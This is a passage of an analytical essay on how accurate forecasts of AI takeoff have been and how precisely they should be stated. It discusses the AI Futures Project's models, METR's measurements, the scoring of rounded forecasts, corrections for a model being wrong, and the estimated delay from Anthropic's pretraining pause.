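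The measurement could also be too high. Suppose the model's median was 1.25, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, and that METR's range of 1.3 to 3 covers 80% of the possibilities. Someone who trusted both sources but gave more weight to the more precise one would estimate AI's contribution at about 1.35, if METR's proportional uncertainty applies to AI's part of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues instead treated 1.7 as roughly correct when they filtered the model's runs. Their decision to trust METR over their own model may have been right, but it was a judgement that didn't follow from the equations, and it led to most of the change in their forecast.

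People working without the model were surprised too. Zvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. So the model did no worse than some of the best-informed forecasters. Some researchers at AI companies had been predicting automated research sooner than the AI Futures Project did. The project gave those predictions little weight in April, but they now look more accurate than its own. Other researchers expected slower progress, though, so an outsider would have needed to know which ones to believe.

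### What agreement between methods is worth

In August, the team was encouraged that three methods, based on time horizons, revenue and coding uplift, agreed. Kokotajlo also noted that running the *AI 2027* scenario at 75% speed gave a similar answer. Within three months, METR's report differed from what the model underlying all three methods had predicted.

The agreement between the three methods couldn't have revealed the error in their shared equations, because it affected all three. The comparison with *AI 2027* didn't use the model directly, but Kokotajlo had also helped write that scenario.

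Statisticians have a formula for how much agreement like this is worth. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging this many independent forecasts:

equivalent independent forecasts = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Three forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.15 independent forecasts. Adding more methods of the same kind hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or 1.25.

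Nobody has measured the correlation between the AI Futures Project's methods, but the November forecasts have a similar problem. Lifland and colleagues used six ways to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
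| Gain in research speed per point on the capability index, extended | July or December 2027 |
| A small model by Tom Davidson | during 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks, extended | late 2027 |
| Employees' reports of uplift, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

Most of these methods depend on information from one company, Anthropic, even though they look varied. If Anthropic's employees overestimate how much AI helps them, or if its test scores exaggerate real progress, several of the forecast dates would move later together. Davidson's small model also assumes that software improvements alone can produce a takeoff, so its date can't be evidence that they will.

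The table shows that the forecast of 2027 doesn't depend entirely on feedback. The straight-line method assumes progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating, and still gives a date in 2027. To reject that date, someone who doubts a software intelligence explosion would therefore have to question either the recent pace or the level of research taste that counts as superhuman.

Naam's evidence of a widening gap between test results and OpenAI's real work gives some reason to doubt the recent pace. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a smaller gap, with time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at a half or a third of those on METR's tests. Its author doesn't think the gap is growing quickly. They could both be right, because Naam measures performance at an 80% success rate, while the Redwood author discusses a 50%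 success rate. Which rate matters more depends on how hard it is for a researcher to notice and fix an AI's failures.

The Redwood post also reports an error in the other direction. Its author had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tests. The author now estimates a factor of about 20 and thinks well over 100 is plausible. A single trend can't describe all these kinds of work, and the forecasters who agreed on a date in August were mostly extending averages across them.

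### Experts and superforecasters

Unaided judgement is the main alternative to these models, and its record on AI is also mixed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants estimated the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions about world events, put it at 2.3%, and domain experts put it at 8.6%. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

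This favours the experts by a factor of 3.7, but neither group did well. A forecast of even odds would have beaten the experts' forecast by a factor of 5.8. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on elections, wars and economic figures, where assuming slow change usually works, but that assumption failed on this question.

Shorter-term forecasts had smaller errors, and the errors went in both directions. Respondents to AI Digest's AI 2025 survey predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. *AI 2027* had also predicted too high a score on this test. The respondents predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' combined revenue, while *AI 2027* came close on OpenAI's. Revenue had been multiplying every year, and that trend was a better guide than the respondents' sense of how much customers would pay.

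These were fair tests because the questions had fixed deadlines. Questions that ask when something will happen are easier to misread. Suppose experts are perfectly calibrated and give a median of 2030 for each of ten milestones. About five will arrive before 2030. Anyone who checks in 2026 can count only the milestones that have already arrived, all of which came early, so the experts will look far too cautious even though their forecasts were sound. Lists of AI achievements that arrived years ahead of expectations have this bias unless they also include the predictions that are late or still open.

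The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel should eventually provide better evidence. It repeatedly surveys the same specialists and superforecasters, so researchers can see who changes their forecasts and whether the changes make them more accurate. So far the panel, including its 2026 waves, has collected many more forecasts than can be checked, because many of its questions concern 2030 or later.

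### How much the results can tell us

Formal models have been most accurate for quantities with long, steady records. Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close, and a typical run of the April 2025 model matched the growth of METR's 80% time horizon for most of a year. Formal models were least accurate for quantities that were hard to measure even at the time, such as algorithmic progress and AI's effect on research speed. Forecasts based on judgement were reasonably accurate for test scores a year ahead but poor for a mathematical achievement three years ahead. No method has yet been tested on predicting when an Automated Coder will arrive.

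Models and judgement are also harder to compare for AI than for energy costs, where researchers applied both to the same technologies and dates. AI forecasters have mostly answered different questions, and the people who build the models choose many of the inputs by judgement. *AI 2027* is the extreme case. The December 2025 model corrected many of the serious errors in its model, but by November 2026 the *AI 2027* scenario had come closer to AI's measured effect on research than the corrected model's forecasts had. The errors may have offset others that nobody had noticed.

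There are few independent results to learn from, because test scores, revenue, time horizons and research speed all rose together between 2020 and 2026, at a handful of companies using similar methods. If twenty predictions about these measures have errors with a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula for combining forecasts they are worth about two independent ones. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI but always guessed that it would improve faster than others expected would have beaten Bio Anchors on algorithms, superforecasters on the Olympiad, survey respondents on revenue and the AI Futures Project on research speed, but would have lost on SWE-bench in 2025.

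## Whether precise numbers are warranted

Despite this mixed record, forecasters still give dates to the month and probabilities to the percentage point. In December 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated how many days a training delay at Anthropic would postpone dangerous AI. Such precision is worthwhile if the extra digits are informative, don't mislead readers, and would change someone's decision.

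### What forecasters lose by rounding

The best evidence on whether precise numbers are informative comes from forecasts about world politics. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) uses 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. Participants gave percentages for questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a set date. Many analysts think such questions are too complicated for percentages. One intelligence textbook suggests that an analyst who says 70% instead of 60% may only be expressing a stronger belief.

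The researchers rounded the finished forecasts to match the ways in which analysts usually express uncertainty, then scored the rounded versions.

| Way of expressing a chance | Number of categories |
|---|---|
| Whole percentages | 101 |
| Standard phrases such as "very unlikely" | 7 |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 3 |
| "We judge that" an event will happen, or won't | 2 |

Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, including under different scoring rules, on different kinds of question and over the tournament's longer time spans. The loss of accuracy didn't depend on extreme probabilities, though Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped most with very rare events.

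Rounding probabilities to a few broad categories can make forecasts of very unlikely events much less accurate, even when it has little effect on forecasts in general. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If events forecast at 1% happen 1% of the time, those forecasts score 0.0099 on average. The lowest of seven equal categories runs from 0 to 14%, and rounding the 1% forecasts to its midpoint, about 7%, makes their average score 38% worse. For accurate forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 100%, rounding to the midpoints of seven categories worsens the average score by only about 1%, compared with about 6% for three categories and 12.5% for two.

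Rounding can also improve forecasts. Suppose that events a forecaster rates at 70% happen only two points more often than events rated at 60%. Calling them all 65% would then be more accurate. In general, if *b* is the rise in actual frequency for each point of stated probability, and *w* is the width of a category, rounding changes the average score by:

(2*b* − 1) × *w*² ÷ 12

Rounding therefore does harm when *b* is above one half, as the tournament results suggest it was for a broad range of forecasters.

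Nobody knows *b* for forecasts of takeoff. Most tournament questions closed within a year, so participants could see their scores and adjust. Results from those questions can't show that anyone can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance for an unprecedented event several years away. They are better evidence for stating percentages on questions about next year's AI revenue or test scores, which resemble the tournament's questions.

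### How finely to state a date

How precise a forecast date should be depends on how uncertain it is. Rounding to the nearest year adds 1/12 of a squared year to the variance. If a forecast has a standard error of three years, its variance is 9, and rounding adds less than 1%. If the standard error is six months, the variance is 0.25, and rounding adds a third. Naming a month is therefore reasonable for a milestone expected next year but adds almost nothing to a forecast for the mid-2030s.

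Survey dates are often less certain than they look. Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a question can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the milestone's definition stays the same. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved by 13 years between two surveys held a year apart.

Extra digits help people who track revisions. For the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Eli Lifland reconstructed two forecasters' medians back to 2018. He had to treat a forecast of "2030" as the middle of 2030 because nobody had recorded which part of the year the forecaster meant.

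### Probabilities that hold only inside a model

The economist Charles Manski examines the assumptions behind a forecaster's number, which rounding studies leave aside. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he criticises the Congressional Budget Office for often giving a single figure when it predicts how a bill will change the American federal deficit over ten years. In March 2010, for example, it estimated that health-care reform would cut deficits by $138 billion by 2019. He argues that stronger assumptions make a conclusion more precise but less credible, and that a single figure hides this tradeoff.

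Forecasts of time horizons also gain precision from stronger assumptions. An analyst who assumes only that each doubling will take between 3.5 and 14 months can conclude that growth from 4 hours to 160 hours will take between 19 and 75 months. Narrowing that range to 37 months requires assuming that every doubling takes exactly seven months. Showing both results lets readers see how much of the precision comes from the extra assumption.

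Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith use "model-land" to mean the imaginary world in which a model's equations are true. If 80% of simulation runs reach a milestone by 2030, the chance of reaching it by then is 80% in model-land. *Escape from Model-Land* (2019) describes two ways to turn this into a claim about the real world. Modellers can compare many forecasts with results they didn't use to build the model, or experts can judge how far the model is likely to be wrong. Takeoff modellers have to rely mainly on expert judgement.

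In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used expert judgement in this way, expressing less confidence in several of its warming projections than the model results alone would suggest. It took the range that contained the middle 90% of model results and called it only "likely", which it defines as a chance of at least 66%.

Andrea Saltelli and colleagues made a broader set of demands in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (2020), published in *Nature* early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They want modellers to test how uncertain assumptions affect the result, avoid detail that the evidence can't support, and admit what nobody knows. Modellers should also consider whose interests shaped the model and what harm its numbers might do, they argue, and politicians can use a model to avoid responsibility for a decision. Unlike Kapoor and Narayanan, who reject numerical estimates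 of extinction risk as a basis for policy, these critics mostly want numbers to come with an honest account of their limits.

### Allowing for a wrong model

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed correcting risk estimates for the chance that the argument behind them is wrong. They discussed safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. If an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the argument contains a mistake may be far greater.

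Calculations of this kind have failed before. In 1954, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons, about two and a half times the expected amount, because the bomb's designers had assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Calculating the rest more precisely wouldn't have revealed the error.

The correction for an event X is:

P(X) = P(X | model sound) × P(sound) + P(X | model unsound) × P(unsound)

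Suppose a model gives X a 1% chance. There is a 20% chance that the model is unsound, and if it is, X has a 30% chance:

0.01 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.008 + 0.060 = 6.8%

Almost nine-tenths of the answer comes from outside the model. If the modellers spent a year refining their 1% to 0.1%, the answer would fall only to 6.1%. The two guesses about unsoundness matter much more:

| Chance that the model is unsound | X has a 10% chance if so | 30% chance if so | 50% chance if so |
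|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| 40% | 4.6% | 12.6% | 20.6% |

The correction changes middling probabilities proportionally much less. With the original guesses, a model result of 50% becomes 46%. Forecasters should therefore be most suspicious of model results close to 0% or 100%. The August model gave the speed-up of November 2026 less than a 4% chance, and the same correction would have raised that limit to about 9%.

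The correction requires two numbers that are also doubtful, the probability that the model is unsound and the probability of X if it is. The record of similar models gives some guidance on the first. The AI Futures Project's first model contained errors that shifted its forecasts by years, and November's evidence differed from what its successor predicted. Given that record, a 20% chance of a serious fault looks low for models of this kind. The probability of X if the model is unsound should come from evidence the model leaves out, such as a simple trend or how often similar events have happened.

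Some forecasters already make a similar adjustment informally. Halstead cut the chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. If Halstead saw a 20% chance that the August model was unsound, these cuts imply that, with an unsound model, the chances would be about 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Publishing both the chance that the model is unsound and the forecasts for that case would let readers dispute either one.

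### A delay of two to three days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The next day, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to modelling by Lifland's group, though the group thought the true figure was slightly higher.

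The post also estimated the effects of waiting periods, during which a company can't use a new AI to develop more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

| Waiting period for each new AI | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
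| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A simple calculation shows why a six-week pause in pretraining might cost so little. Research continues during the pause, but without help from the next AI. If that AI would make research faster by a fraction *g*, the loss is:

days lost = 42 × *g* ÷ (1 + *g*)

If the next AI made research 6% faster, the loss would be 2.4 days. If it made research 42% faster, the loss would be about 12 days. A 42% increase is what we would see if AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, the two values Lifland and colleagues used to filter their model. This calculation leaves out the extra six weeks of improvements that could go into the delayed training run, which would reduce the loss, and later feedback, which could increase it.

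The sign and rough size of the estimate are therefore fairly secure. Pausing one training run while research continues should delay dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, and quite possibly by only days. In the simple calculation, the pause causes as much delay as the 14-day rule's two weeks only if the next AI makes research at least 50% faster.

The estimate is not precise enough to separate two days from three. It depends on how much a new AI speeds up research, which the group misjudged in August. The true figure could be close to zero if another company reached the dangerous capabilities first. The length of the pause is also uncertain, since Anthropic said "at least" six weeks, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original start date. If the effect is proportional to the length of the pause, the estimate for a ten-week pause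 would be 3 to 5 days.

Anthropic said it would use the pause to improve its security and the alignment of its AI. The figure of 2 to 3 days doesn't measure those benefits, and nobody had estimated them, so someone who judged the pause by that figure alone would count them as zero.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Lifland's group publishes its forecasts partly to persuade people to prevent what it forecasts. In November, Lifland and colleagues argued that if a Superhuman AI Researcher was coming in 2027, a pause or substantial slowdown was extremely urgent. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and that the organisation behind it now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Gary Marcus argues in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that such forecasts can have the opposite effect by helping AI companies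 raise money.

A public forecast can still be accurate if the forecaster allows for the reaction to it, as the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954. Suppose a milestone would have a 60% chance by 2028 if nobody made a forecast, but governments respond to alarming forecasts by slowing AI down. If a forecast of *q* lowers the chance to 0.6 − 0.3*q*, publishing 60% makes the true chance 42%. The forecast that stays correct after publication is the solution of:

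*q* = 0.6 − 0.3*q*

This gives 46%. The method works only if the forecaster knows how strongly people will react, and nobody has measured that for AI.

The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if AI advanced as fast as was technically feasible. In August, it admitted that it had been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its supplementary material had implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had assumed there would be no such slowdowns.

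That is a reasonable choice, but readers who want to know what will actually happen need another step. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance before 2028 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and that a slowdown has a 30% chance. The overall probability is:

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 38%

A headline that omits the condition therefore overstates the chance by 12 points. The condition also has to be specific. The November forecast assumes no "substantial deliberate slowdown", which presumably doesn't cover a pause that adds three days but might cover a legal waiting period that adds two months. Unless forecasters set the threshold in advance, they and their critics can argue afterwards about whether a missed date counts against the forecast.

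### From a most likely year to a prediction

Misreporting a number can do more damage than rounding it. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving in 2025, 12% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 15% in 2028, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years. The most likely single year is 2027, but the milestone has an 80% chance of arriving in some other year, and the median is late 2028.

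Reporters confused these figures when covering the AI Futures Project's new model in January 2026. The group complained that the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied it was once confident about 2027. Some outlets, including the *Washington Post*, had also compared the old most likely year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median for AI at the level of top human experts had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Starting from 2027 makes the change look a year longer. The *Irish Examiner*'s *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

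The group accepted some of the blame because it hadn't prominently reported its old medians or its new most likely year. It has since added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*, but many people will remember the year in a scenario's title without ever reading its foreword.

Vague words can mislead people as badly as precise numbers can. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", as Friedman and colleagues recount, and Kennedy took this to mean good odds. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, as saying there is "a reasonable chance" that AI will cause mass deaths or the overthrow of the government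 within six months. Readers could take that to mean 5% or 50%.

Describing forecasts in words can also make similar estimates sound opposed. Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher will "likely" arrive in 2027, whereas Zvi puts the chance below 50%, though not far below. Their probabilities could be only ten points apart.

Experiments give some reason to prefer numbers. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports a survey of national security professionals on whether precise probabilities distort their decisions. People who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering information. But when people estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if they were poor forecasters. So false precision may be a greater danger for people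 who build a model than for those who read its results.

### Uncertainty in both directions

Some readers make the opposite mistake and treat an uncertain forecast as evidence that the event is far away. When Kokotajlo's forecast moved later, Marcus wrote that human-level AI was not coming in President Trump's second term "and never was". He may turn out to be right, but Kokotajlo's forecast didn't justify that confidence. Its median of around 2030 implies roughly even odds of an earlier date, including some chance before the term ends in January 2029.

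A faulty model can give a date that is too late, as Bio Anchors apparently did, so the chance that a model is wrong is no reason not to worry. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander calls the mistake of treating it as one the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy.

Suppose a forecast follows a bell curve centred on the start of 2035. With a standard deviation of three years, the chance of arrival before 2030 is 5%. If the forecaster becomes less certain and increases the standard deviation to eight years, the chance rises to 27%. Someone who worries about early arrival should find the less certain forecast more alarming.

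Wider uncertainty can also make early arrival less likely. If the curve is centred on mid-2027, widening its standard deviation from one year to five lowers the chance of arrival before 2030 from 99% to 69%. Doubts about a model are a reason to move probability towards the dates that other evidence supports, which could be earlier or later.

### When a decision depends on the digits

Even an informative digit may not affect a decision. Suppose a precaution costs $6 million and prevents a loss of $20 million, so it is worth taking only if the risk is above 30%. If the true risk is 28% and rounding turns it into 32%, someone will take the precaution by mistake, at an expected loss of 6 − 0.28 × 20, or $0.4 million. Rounding errors change a decision only when the probability is near the threshold, where a wrong decision does the least harm.

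Precision matters more for small probabilities of disaster. Rounding a risk of 0.1% up to 7% multiplies it by 70, and could make a government spend far too much on preventing it. But the chance that the model is faulty also matters most for very small risks, so many decimal places are seldom justified there either.

RAND advises preparing for a range of dates, which further reduces the need for precision. Zvi likewise argues that a plan is bad if it depends on AI arriving after 2027 or if it fails when AI takes longer. Planners can check a plan against both requirements without deciding whether the chance of a 2027 arrival is 45% or 55%.

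### Rules for reporting a forecast

Forecasters can keep the information in a precise number and reduce the risk of misleading people by following a few rules:

- Give a range and its probability, and say whether the central figure is a median or a most likely value. Rounding to about a tenth of the width of an 80% range costs almost no accuracy.
- Name the two or three inputs that move the result most, and show the result at low and high values of each.
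- State any condition, such as no deliberate slowdown, and estimate how likely it is to hold.
- Publish past forecasts of the same milestone, using the same statistic each time.
- Give a probability that the model is wrong enough to matter, and a separate forecast for that case.

Past forecasts are especially helpful because they show how large a normal revision is. The AI Futures Project has published its forecasters' median dates for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

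| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Between April and November 2025, Lifland's median shifted later by four years. By November 2026, every forecaster in the group gave such AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. Given this history, the "January" in January 2035 had no practical meaning.

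Under these rules, the estimate for Anthropic's pause might read: "If research continues and no rival develops dangerous capabilities first, a pause of six to ten weeks would probably delay them by one day to two weeks. The delay depends mainly on how much the next AI would speed up research, and there is perhaps a 20% chance that our model is wrong enough for the true delay to fall outside this range." The range and the 20% are illustrative, but a legislator could use such a statement to compare the pause with a 60-day waiting period without relying on the model to distinguish a two-day delay from a three-day one.
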